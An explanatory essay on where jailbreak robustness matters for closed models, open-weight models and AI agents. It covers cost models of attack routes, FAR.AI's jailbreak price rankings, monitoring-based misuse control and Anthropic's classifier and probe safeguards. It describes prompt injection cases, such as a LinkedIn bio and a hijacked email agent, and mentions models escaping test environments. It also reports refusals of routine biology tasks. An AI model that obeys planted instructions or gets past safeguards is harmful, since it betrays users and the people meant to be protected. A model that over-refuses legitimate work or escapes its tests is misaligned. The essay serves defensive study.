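# Where Resistance to Jailbreaks Matters: Closed Models, Open Weights and Agents

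## Three kinds of access and the attacker's cheapest route

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards against harmful use. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not want them to help anyone make a nerve agent or break into a hospital's computers. Their safeguards include training the model to decline such requests (refusal training) and running safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check inputs or outputs and block the dangerous ones. Other safeguards include monitoring accounts, banning some users and asking others to prove who they are. A system's input-level robustness is how well it keeps to its intended limits when someone crafts inputs to break them.

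Developers spend heavily on making models robust to jailbreaks. It is hard to say how much harm this prevents, because an attacker who cannot jailbreak one model might use another company's model, alter one that anyone can download, or steal an account. To target someone who uses an AI agent (a model that browses, reads email and takes actions on the user's behalf), an attacker can plant instructions in a page that the agent will read. The value of a stronger safeguard depends on how difficult or expensive these alternatives are.

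How much jailbreak resistance matters also depends on who holds the model. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists advantages of openness: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and rely on it without fear that a provider will withdraw it. But the developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, repair safeguards or cut anyone off.

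### Jailbreaks, tampering and injection

It is difficult to check whether a jailbroken model's bomb recipe would work, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used arithmetic instead. They instructed Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to refuse mathematics, and it refused more than 99% of a set of school-level word problems. One of their attacks then filled the prompt with up to 200 sample exchanges in which an AI answers forbidden questions, and the model began answering the problems too. Neither the instruction nor the attack changed the model's weights.

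*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) formalises the idea. The attacker starts with a prompt P that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, such as a cipher or role-play, and sends T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of P, the original request. An answer that fits only the disguise does not count. The paper excludes attackers who can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples they choose.

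Fine-tuning is a form of weight tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activity to remove safeguards or add abilities. In one benign case, the AI search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable model from a Chinese laboratory, to answer questions it had avoided on topics the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity tested the retrained model, *R1 1776*, on more than 1,000 sensitive examples in several languages and reported that its mathematics and reasoning matched the original's. It needed neither a clever prompt nor DeepSeek's help. The same kind of retraining can remove a model's refusal to discuss nerve agents. The explainer *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that a jailbreak only bypasses a safeguard that is still in place, rather than removing it.

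In prompt injection, by contrast, a third party plants instructions in content that an AI agent reads, hoping to make it act against its user. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* describes a software developer who, tired of automated messages from recruiters, added a line to a LinkedIn profile telling any AI that read it to write in Old English and use the address "My Lord". A recruiter had asked for an ordinary sales pitch, but the message that arrived began "My Lord Arthur" and continued in something close to the language of the year 900.

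The software developer Willison (2024) complained that he often saw "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. The confusion matters because the two attacks have different victims. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a more serious case than the LinkedIn one, in which a user asks an agent to deal with overnight email and one message misleads it into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. Attacks of this kind succeed against current systems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) counted 8,648 successes in a public contest against 13 models.

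| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Agent that reads untrusted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A user of the developer's service | Anyone with a copy of the weights | A third party who can put text where the agent will read it |
| What the attacker controls | The prompts; sometimes also examples for the provider's fine-tuning service | The prompts, the weights and any filters around the model | A web page, email, document or listing, but neither the weights nor the user's request |
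| Who suffers the harm | Mostly people outside the conversation | Mostly people outside the conversation | Usually the user, whose data, money or decisions the agent handles |
| What the defender can still change after release | Training, classifiers, account bans, access, and whether the model stays available at all | Nothing in copies that people already hold; only later versions | Training and monitors, plus the agent's permissions and the points at which it must ask the user |

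With a closed or open-weight model, the user is the attacker and safeguards exist to keep them from getting what they ask for, whereas an agent's user is usually the victim and wants the safeguards to work. Some defences therefore do not carry over to agents, such as banning accounts, which does little against an attacker who has no account and only wrote a web page. But an agent's user may be willing to help with safeguards in ways an attacker would not, for example by confirming a payment before the agent makes it.

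The columns overlap. An agent can run on either kind of model, and its own user can try to jailbreak it. Open-weight models can also be jailbroken, though someone who can remove the refusals has less reason to try. Closed weights do not prevent all tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that some providers let customers adapt a closed model through a fine-tuning service, where the provider can at least screen the data.

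The bottom row of the table matters most for what follows. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates it with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it cannot recall the copies on other people's machines. Agents are closer to closed models in this respect. OpenAI describes repeatedly finding new attacks on its browser agent internally and shipping fixes before outsiders use them.

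### The cheapest route

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a standard way in computer security to reason about an attacker with several options, using a safe as the example. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for someone to install the safe badly. Any one of these is enough, so the cost of getting in is the cost of the cheapest option. When an attack requires several steps, its cost is the sum of their costs.

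Apply this to someone who wants a capability that a closed model has and its safeguards withhold. Let J be the cost of a jailbreak, and let A be the cost of the cheapest substitute route, meaning the cheapest other way to the same capability. The attacker pays min(J, A), the smaller of the two. If the developer's work raises the cost of a jailbreak from J to J′, the attacker's cost goes up by

**gain = min(J′, A) − min(J, A)**

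As long as J is below A, jailbreaking is the attacker's cheapest route, so hardening the model against jailbreaks raises the cost of the attack. Once J passes A, the attacker switches to the alternative, and further hardening has no effect on that cost. Hardening can therefore add at most the initial gap, A − J, and it adds nothing if A is below J from the start.

The following figures are invented, purely to show the arithmetic.

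| Jailbreak cost before (J) | Jailbreak cost after (J′) | Cheapest substitute (A) | Attacker pays before | Attacker pays after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $300 | $1,000 | $700 |
| $300 | $14,000 | $2,000 | $300 | $2,000 | $1,700 |
| $300 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $300 | $2,000 | $1,700 |
| $300 | $14,000 | $200 | $200 | $200 | $0 |

If a substitute costs $2,000, raising the jailbreak's cost from $300 to $14,000 adds $1,700 to the attacker's bill. Raising it further to $50,000 adds nothing. If someone then publishes a downloadable model with the same capability and the substitute's cost, A, falls to $200, none of the developer's work adds to the attacker's bill, even though the safeguards are as strong as before and would do just as well in a test.

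The same arithmetic applies to work on the substitutes. While a jailbreak costs $300, raising A from $2,000 to $5,000 doesn't raise the attacker's cost, because the jailbreak is still cheaper. Once the jailbreak costs $14,000, the same change adds $3,000. Each measure is worth more when the other is in place, so for a developer who controls only J, the value of raising it can depend on what others do, including competitors. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold, so the cheapest substitute for one company's model may be a jailbreak of another's.

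Schneier gives the example of PGP, a program for encrypting email, whose users once argued over whether its keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. The choice hardly mattered, because someone who wanted to read the messages could record the victim's keystrokes far more easily than break either key. Schneier compares relying on the longer key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs straight into it.

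### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that every route gives the attacker the same capability. If the $200 model in the example is clearly worse at chemistry than the closed one, A is whatever it costs to make up the difference, not $200. If nothing available can make it up, A is in effect infinite, and every dollar added to J raises the attacker's cost. A jailbreak can also make the model less accurate. Nikolić and colleagues found that attacks which heavily rewrote the question cut accuracy by up to 92%, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this loss shrinks as models improve, to an average of 7.7% for the strongest Claude model tested.

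Some of an attacker's risks and delays are also hard to measure in money. A jailbreaker works on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer ban repeat offenders and report the worst cases to the authorities, and that the evaluation add the time lost to each ban to the time an attack takes. Someone running a downloaded model at home faces none of this, so a cautious attacker may prefer tampering with one even where the jailbreak costs less. But if a downloadable equivalent is still months away, an attacker in a hurry has to deal with the closed model's safeguards.

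The values of J and A for a given model differ from one attacker to another. An engineer with the right hardware may be able to retrain a large model in an afternoon, while most people can't do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is the few who are highly motivated. Hardening can therefore stop many casual misusers while making no difference to the people who could do the most damage.

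Attackers also differ in how much they will pay. In the invented example with A at $2,000, hardening deters attackers willing to spend between $300 and $2,000, while those willing to spend more switch to the substitute. Whether the $1,700 was well spent depends on how many attackers are in the first group and how dangerous they are.

Clymer and colleagues do roughly this calculation for novices with under $30,000. They estimate how a novice's chance of causing large-scale harm grows with the time spent trying, and how much time novices are willing to spend. From these they calculate the risk with the model released and its safeguards in place, and subtract the risk if the developer had never released it. The unreleased case corresponds to A, since it covers everything an attacker could do without the model. This is a better tool than a comparison of two prices, but it relies on experts' guesses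 about how determined such people are, and nobody has good data on that.

The effort each route takes can change. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Whoever finds one can share it, and J then falls sharply for everyone until the developer patches the flaw. Substitutes also take less effort once one person uploads a tampered model, and no patch can reverse that. The *International AI Safety Report* raises the possibility that an open-weight release can also lower J, because attackers can study the open model in private for flaws that similar closed models share.

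Defenders have to guess at A. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected (Böhme and Moore, 2010). But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases without the card present faster than the banks had foreseen, and losses there rose well above the forecast. In Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker knows every route's cost and takes the cheapest if the attack is profitable, while the defender has only estimates. In this model, a defender who can respond after each attack does well to protect a few things first and use the attacks to find the weak points, while one who must settle everything in advance and is very unsure of the costs ends up protecting nothing.

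That contrast resembles the one between closed and open release, and it favours closed models, but the analogy is limited. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, and waiting to see which attack works, though reasonable for card fraud, is a terrible policy for biological weapons.

An attacker usually has to pay for more than the capability. Someone planning a chemical attack also needs materials, a place to work and some practical skill, and under Schneier's rule for necessary steps, these costs add to the cost of the advice. If the other costs come to $50,000 (another invented figure), an extra $1,700 raises the total by about 3%.

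A has a different meaning for agents, because the substitutes for prompt injection are other ways to reach the same victim, such as a phishing email, malware or a stolen password. A thief who wants a particular person's bank statements gains little from an unguarded model on their own computer, because the statements are in the victim's mailbox and the victim chose the agent that has access to it. A downloadable model may help the thief write a phishing email, but it does not replace that agent. Thieves who do not care whom they rob can also move to users of a weaker agent. A robust agent then still protects its own users, even if the total number of victims stays the same.

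Injection also takes more than one step. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a stranger. The effort for each adds up. The developer can make the attack harder by making the agent harder to fool or by having it ask the user before any data leaves. If the attack becomes hard enough, phishing the user directly takes less effort.

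## Four views on where robustness pays off

People who agree that attackers take the easiest route still disagree about where robustness is worth the effort, mainly because they guess differently about how hard each route is. They hold roughly four positions, which are partly compatible. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI testing group FAR.AI, has argued for parts of several.

### Safeguards on the best closed models come first

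FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes this case most directly. In July 2026 it ranked four leading closed models by what it would cost to jailbreak them, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains why it thinks the ranking matters:

1. The most capable models can already help a malicious person cause mass harm, and the possible harm grows as they improve.
2. For the most dangerous capabilities, safeguards are "the main barrier" between the model's skills and someone who wants to misuse them.
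3. An attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest leading models within reach.
4. Strong safeguards are possible now, because some developers already run them and have described their methods in public.

Conclusion: developers of the most capable models should first bring their safeguards up to the standard that the best-defended models already meet.

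OpenAI reasons similarly about its own models. Its *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the Astra model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that a model at this level requires stronger safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists safeguards that block requests among the company's main protections. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI has also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not yet met its safety standards, though those standards also cover models that escape their test environments.

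Anthropic's safeguards make its model Claude less useful. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave described asking Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments. The system treated this as a biology question and handed it to a less capable model. Gleave thinks that restricting harmless questions along with dangerous ones makes biology easier to guard, but that this is much harder to do for hacking, because requests for malicious code look a lot like the ordinary programming that earns AI companies their money.

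Some attackers do try to break safeguards rather than avoid them. Gleave cited Cambridge researchers who found that the jihadist group Boko Haram was using language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and was training its cells to jailbreak the models.

The evidence for the fourth premise is fairly good. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's tests, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. Timm and colleagues, who ran the tests, also compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Of the attacks that experts chose, ten were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the other four subjects were no better protected. Gleave suspects that some companies never made chemical and nuclear safeguards a top priority, although dangerous questions are also easier to identify in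 biology.

Gleave worked on the problem for a decade and for most of that time expected attackers to keep the advantage, but now thinks defenders have it, at least against people who want detailed help over a long conversation. An attacker only has to flip one label to fool an image classifier, but getting help with a weapon requires the model to understand the harmful goal and go along with it for thousands of words, without any monitor noticing.

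Davies reports a less encouraging result in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's site. Testers broke every system they tried, although the time they needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. This doesn't refute the argument, since longer attacks take more effort and some attackers will give up.

An unguarded model that was just as useful for the same attacks would weaken the argument far more. FAR.AI partly concedes this in its third premise, because an attacker who can choose among models gains nothing by attacking the best-defended one. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, which FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak. He therefore sees closed-model safeguards mainly as a way to gain time. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*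 also has a provision for the case in which another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Open models and a prepared society

If safeguards on closed models buy time, someone has to use the time. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue for technical safeguards on open models, new standards, and preparation by society at large. *The Open-Weight Problem*, which is mostly about biological weapons, asks for more money for safety work at the earliest stage of training. Together they give this argument:

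1. Open-weight models are only modestly behind the best closed ones, and the gap is closing.
2. Once people run a model on their own machines, its developer can't monitor it, patch it or take it back.
3. Refusal training teaches a model not to use dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights. A skilled user can strip out the refusals, and others can download a copy that someone has already stripped.
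4. Changes made before or during the main training, such as leaving dangerous material out of the data, may be harder to undo.

Conclusion: effort should go into what developers put into open models before release, and into preparing society for the abilities that will spread anyway.

Özcan and colleagues put the performance gap at about 15%. OpenAI, which sells closed models, also supports the first premise. In its cybersecurity action plan, it expects that advanced hacking ability will not stay with a few American laboratories for long and will "almost certainly" become available worldwide. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time when defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before attackers have it widely. OpenAI can consistently hold this view and spend heavily on safeguards for its closed models,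 since they help to prolong this period.

Losing the ability to patch a model matters most once people share attacks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, warns that people with little skill can reuse one fixed piece of attack text across many harmful requests. Nobody can patch the downloaded copies of the model, so the text will keep working on them.

Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, draw a practical rule from the third premise. Anyone deciding whether to release a model that others can fine-tune, including a closed model with a fine-tuning service, should assume that its refusals are gone and that it will help with anything it can. Under this rule, how often an open model refuses has little bearing on whether to release it, and developers should instead test how much damage it could do without refusals.

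The two measures in the conclusion, leaving out data and preparation, suit different dangers. Leaving out data looks most promising for biology, because few users would miss a model's knowledge of anthrax. It seems unlikely to work for hacking, since nobody can remove that knowledge from a model and leave it good at programming. Preparation looks more promising for hacking. Gleave hopes that AI can eventually help rewrite the world's software to eliminate whole classes of flaws, but points out that nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer it.

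This position would be weakest if closed models kept a lead of several years in the abilities that matter. Their safeguards would then protect the only source of those abilities during that time, and work on open models could wait. Even if the lead is short, data filtering depends on every capable developer doing it. Gleave notes that most open-weight models come from China, so a rule that bound only American companies would not cover most of them.

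### Watching the users instead

In January 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argued that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse of a closed model even if the model was as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4 was then. Their case in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* comes to this:

1. A small team without top experts would need a great deal of advice to build a biological weapon, probably hundreds of queries and possibly thousands.
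2. The company can check every query automatically and have experts read the most suspicious ones.
3. The company can make a ban hurt by asking for a passport before giving access and by reporting offenders to the FBI.
4. An attacker who loses access after one mistake can't keep experimenting until something works.

Conclusion: a company can keep catastrophic misuse of its closed models rare without first making any single model robust.

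They would remove biology from the main model's training data and offer a separate, more expensive model to users who had verified their identity. Several different monitors would check that model. Some might receive only the answers, and others a randomly paraphrased version of the conversation, which makes it harder to write a prompt that gets past them all. The company would ask teams of biologists and AI experts to try to get about 50 dangerous queries through, and would rely on the system only if it was very likely to catch them.

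The monitors don't have to be very good. If each dangerous query has a chance *p* of being flagged, the chance of catching the attacker at least once in *n* queries is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Greenblatt and Shlegeris suppose that the company can afford to have people read one query in a thousand, the monitors pick out only 5% of dangerous queries, and the attacker needs 100 answers. The chance of catching the attacker before they have all 100 is then 99.4%. The table extends their example to other numbers.

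| Queries the attacker needs | Chance of being caught if monitors flag 5% | Chance of being caught if monitors flag 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Even 99.4% isn't enough if many people try, because about one attacker in 200 would get through. Greenblatt and Shlegeris raise this objection themselves and propose a tripwire. If the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models, the company must either close the biology service or make the monitoring much more reliable.

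The formula also assumes that each query carries an independent chance of detection, which overstates the chance of catching an attacker, because a disguise that fools the monitors once will probably fool them again. In the extreme case, where a disguise either always works or never does, the attacker's total risk of detection is 5%, however many queries follow. The mix of monitors and the early bans are meant to prevent this, so the plan still depends on a system that is hard to fool consistently, even if each model in it is easy to fool.

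Account bans are currently a weak deterrent. At a 5% detection rate, an attacker making 100 queries would be caught about five times on average. Hardly anyone would make that many if each detection led to a criminal investigation, but an attacker who only loses an account can open another. Anthropic doesn't allow accounts for people based in China, yet Gleave says everyone they know there has one, because resellers supply them. Gleave would require a deposit of perhaps $500 before an account could use the latest model. Five bans would then cost up to $2,500, which might put off a casual misuser but not a well-funded group.

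Quick repair is the other part of this approach. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Retraining the main model is slow and expensive, but a company can retrain a separate classifier cheaply. Companies are therefore likely to fix a jailbreak that an attacker uses widely.

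Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept a looser standard for hacking. They expected AI to do harm mainly by making hacking cheaper, since thousands of people already do it for a living. They guessed that keeping criminal queries below 100,000 might keep the damage under $100 million. That guess assumed models that were not vastly better than human hackers, and it is hard to apply to a model like Astra. They also say that none of their measures helps with open-weight models.

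The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor move the defences further still from the model. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, which they published in March 2024, argues:

1. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model can't see. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the harm is in the page it links to.
2. An attacker can keep those facts from the model, which must then either help or refuse a great many innocent people.
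3. Defences at the point of attack, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, work whoever wrote the email.

Conclusion: defences against misuse should lie mainly outside models.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for monitoring by the developers of closed models. An analyst who reviews hundreds of past queries from one account has far more context than a model judging a single request. They also allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

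A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to the blanket rule, arguing that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the research centre GovAI, suggests where to draw the line. It prefers measures that reduce or respond to harm, because they interfere less with legitimate use, but accepts fairly blunt limits on what a model can do when the possible harm is severe. This seems right, because email filters can miss some phishing without disaster, but no comparable defence protects people from a released pathogen.

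Monitoring and bans would fail if a few good answers were enough to make a weapon. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think this unlikely but admit that their case may depend on it, and they give a range of 1 to 30 queries for the dangerous version. In the table, the chance of capture falls from near certainty at 100 queries to 40% at ten. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hardest to defend if AI had a catastrophic use that no one could stop at a later step. In 2024 they thought biological weapons did have such steps, since an attacker must still obtain materials, grow cells without killing them and spread the result. But they also acknowledged that AI could help with that work.

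### Agents that strangers can instruct

Everything so far concerns users who want a model to do harm. Willison, in the 2024 post that distinguished prompt injection from jailbreaking, judged prompt injection the far more serious risk, because it is an attack on the applications people build with models. With what OpenAI has published about attacks on its own agents, the argument looks like this:

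1. A useful agent has to read web pages and messages that strangers wrote, and current models sometimes obey instructions planted in them.
2. The agent can use its user's email, files and accounts, so whoever controls the agent can use them too.
3. The attacker needs no account with the developer and no expertise in weapons, only a way to put text where the agent will read it.
4. Bans and identity checks don't reach this attacker. Nor does a downloadable model give the attacker a way into the victim's mailbox.

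Conclusion: robustness matters most in agents that read untrusted content.

The fourth premise makes this case different, because the substitutes that weaken the argument for closed-model safeguards are of little use here. Narayanan and Kapoor treat prompt injection as a separate problem from misuse, and think their argument for putting defences outside the model applies less strongly to problems like it.

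The evidence for the first premise is solid but incomplete. The public contest mentioned earlier showed that people who set out to hijack agents can do it, but not how often criminals try. Someone who puts closed-model safeguards first could also reply that a stolen bank statement does far less harm than a biological attack would. Part of the disagreement is about how to weigh frequent, limited harms against rare, enormous ones, which is hard to do.

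The strongest evidence against the argument would be a restriction that made a hijacked agent harmless with little inconvenience. For example, if asking the user before any data left the mailbox stopped nearly every theft and annoyed hardly anyone, agents would still need protection, but developers could provide it through permissions and confirmations without making the model more robust.

### The questions that divide them

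Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

- What does a jailbreak cost? If a determined amateur can still break the best-defended models cheaply, the case for putting their safeguards first is weak, and so is any plan that relies on monitors of the same quality. FAR.AI's prices are a start, but its tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. The answer also depends on how many replies an attacker needs, since a jailbreak that works for one question may not survive a hundred.

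- Which substitutes exist? A weaker rival or a downloaded model may serve well for phishing and be useless for a nerve agent, so the answer differs from one kind of attack to another.

- Can anyone protect open weights? If leaving out data or some other change in training survives a determined attempt to reverse it, developers can release strong models with much less risk. If nothing survives, the choice is between withholding the most dangerous models and preparing for their misuse.

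- How long does a closed lead last? The length of the lead limits how long closed safeguards can matter, and it is also the time society has to prepare. Gleave has heard of hospitals that take more than a year to update their operating systems, when they may soon need to do it in days. A lead of a few months would be too short for them.

- Do agents need robust models or restricted systems? If limits on what an agent can do will contain the damage, developers can put up with a model that strangers sometimes fool. If those limits also take away what makes agents useful, the model itself has to learn whom to obey.

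## What it costs to break a well-defended closed model

To get a harmful answer from a well-defended closed model, an attacker has to get past several safeguards with the same message. Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks how to make a dangerous bacterium resist antibiotics, and words the request to hide its purpose. Roughly this happens:

1. The model reads the request and may decline it because of its refusal training. For a request in plain words this is usually enough. Without a jailbreak, leading models turned down almost every chemistry and explosives request that Timm and colleagues sent them.
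2. A safety classifier checks the request, then goes on checking the answer while the model writes it. If the classifier's score passes a set limit, the service cuts the answer off. Some developers also monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
3. The developer looks at the account as a whole. One question about bacteria means little, but dozens in a week, most of which the classifier blocked, may lead to a ban.
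4. If the attack worked and the developer learns of it, the developer repairs the flaw and keeps the attack for later tests. OpenAI reran old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra and had automated attackers look for new ones. Anthropic added a classifier after it had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Extra layers of defense help most when they fail on different attacks. Suppose one disguised request in ten gets past the refusal training and one in twenty gets past the classifier (invented figures). If the two fail independently, one in 200 gets past both. If every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the refusal training, one in twenty gets past both, so the refusal training adds no protection beyond the classifier's.

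### Classifiers cheap enough to run on every message

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the model's answer. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of rules, the "constitution". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two together added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which made them hard to use widely.

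The defense was also weak because each classifier saw only half of the conversation, and an answer can look harmless without the question. The attacks that exploited this made the model less useful. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Someone who kept looking could probably find an attack that reduced the model's performance less.

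Anthropic first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. The company then added a smaller classifier in front, which screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to the larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it only sends what it flags to the larger one for a second check.

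The largest saving came from a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the main model has already computed. While a language model writes, it produces long lists of internal values called activations. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

**p(harmful) = σ(W · a + b)**

Here *a* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are the learned numbers, and σ is a function that converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one), while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion operations. During training, Anthropic averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not trigger it.

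In the final system the probe checks everything. When its score is high enough, a separate classifier looks too, and the system combines their scores:

**final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier**

Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a classifier are more independent than those of two classifiers, so together they catch more. Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. Out of every million messages, the probe would send about 55,000 for a second look and the system would refuse about 500.

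Anthropic tested each version by paying outsiders to look for one technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. A technique that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk finding.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Attempts by testers | High-risk findings | Findings per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
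|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk technique took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a technique that worked on all eight questions.

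The evidence that the new system uses less computing is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by luck alone. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between rounds. The figures support the claim that the new system is about as hard to break as the old one, and perhaps harder, while using a twenty-eighth of the computing.

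Even when no one fully breaks a system in such a contest, the best attackers may still be able to. No tester in the paid programme found a technique that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### What harmless users lose

An average refusal rate of 0.05% across all users can understate how often Claude refuses biologists, because most users never ask about pathogens. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gave AI systems 61 routine research tasks and 46 that resembled real research but hid a danger. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the dangerous ones. Many refused the routine tasks at least as often as the dangerous ones.

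Classifiers may not be responsible for all of this blocked legitimate work. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* notes that outsiders cannot separate a closed provider's classifiers from its other safeguards. But it makes little difference to a biologist which safeguard blocked their work. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering similar harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would come first if only refusals counted.

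Safeguards also take time. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened protections against hacking and against the model's own unauthorised actions.

### FAR.AI's price list

For its July 2026 ranking, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four closed models. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software picked 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester picked the other 500. The attacks needed only ordinary paid access to each developer's API.

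The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical questions, reviewed by outside specialists, that had little or no innocent use. The other half were openly harmful.

FAR.AI first tested each attack on eight requests in a domain. If the attack worked on at least half, it was tested on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, on all 72. FAR.AI called it a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

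AI graders decided whether an attack had succeeded by checking that the answer was helpful, kept to the request and contained enough of the harmful detail. FAR.AI's staff checked the graders against 600 human-labelled answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the totals below are more likely too low than too high.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert picks | Average spend per random find |
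|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that the $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain. But the technical report counts any attack that was universal in at least one domain, and most of the random finds worked in only one.

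It is also an average over 63 finds, when a real attacker needs only one and has to be sure that it works. The technical report has a second estimate for that person, who tries each candidate on eight requests and tests the promising ones on about a hundred:

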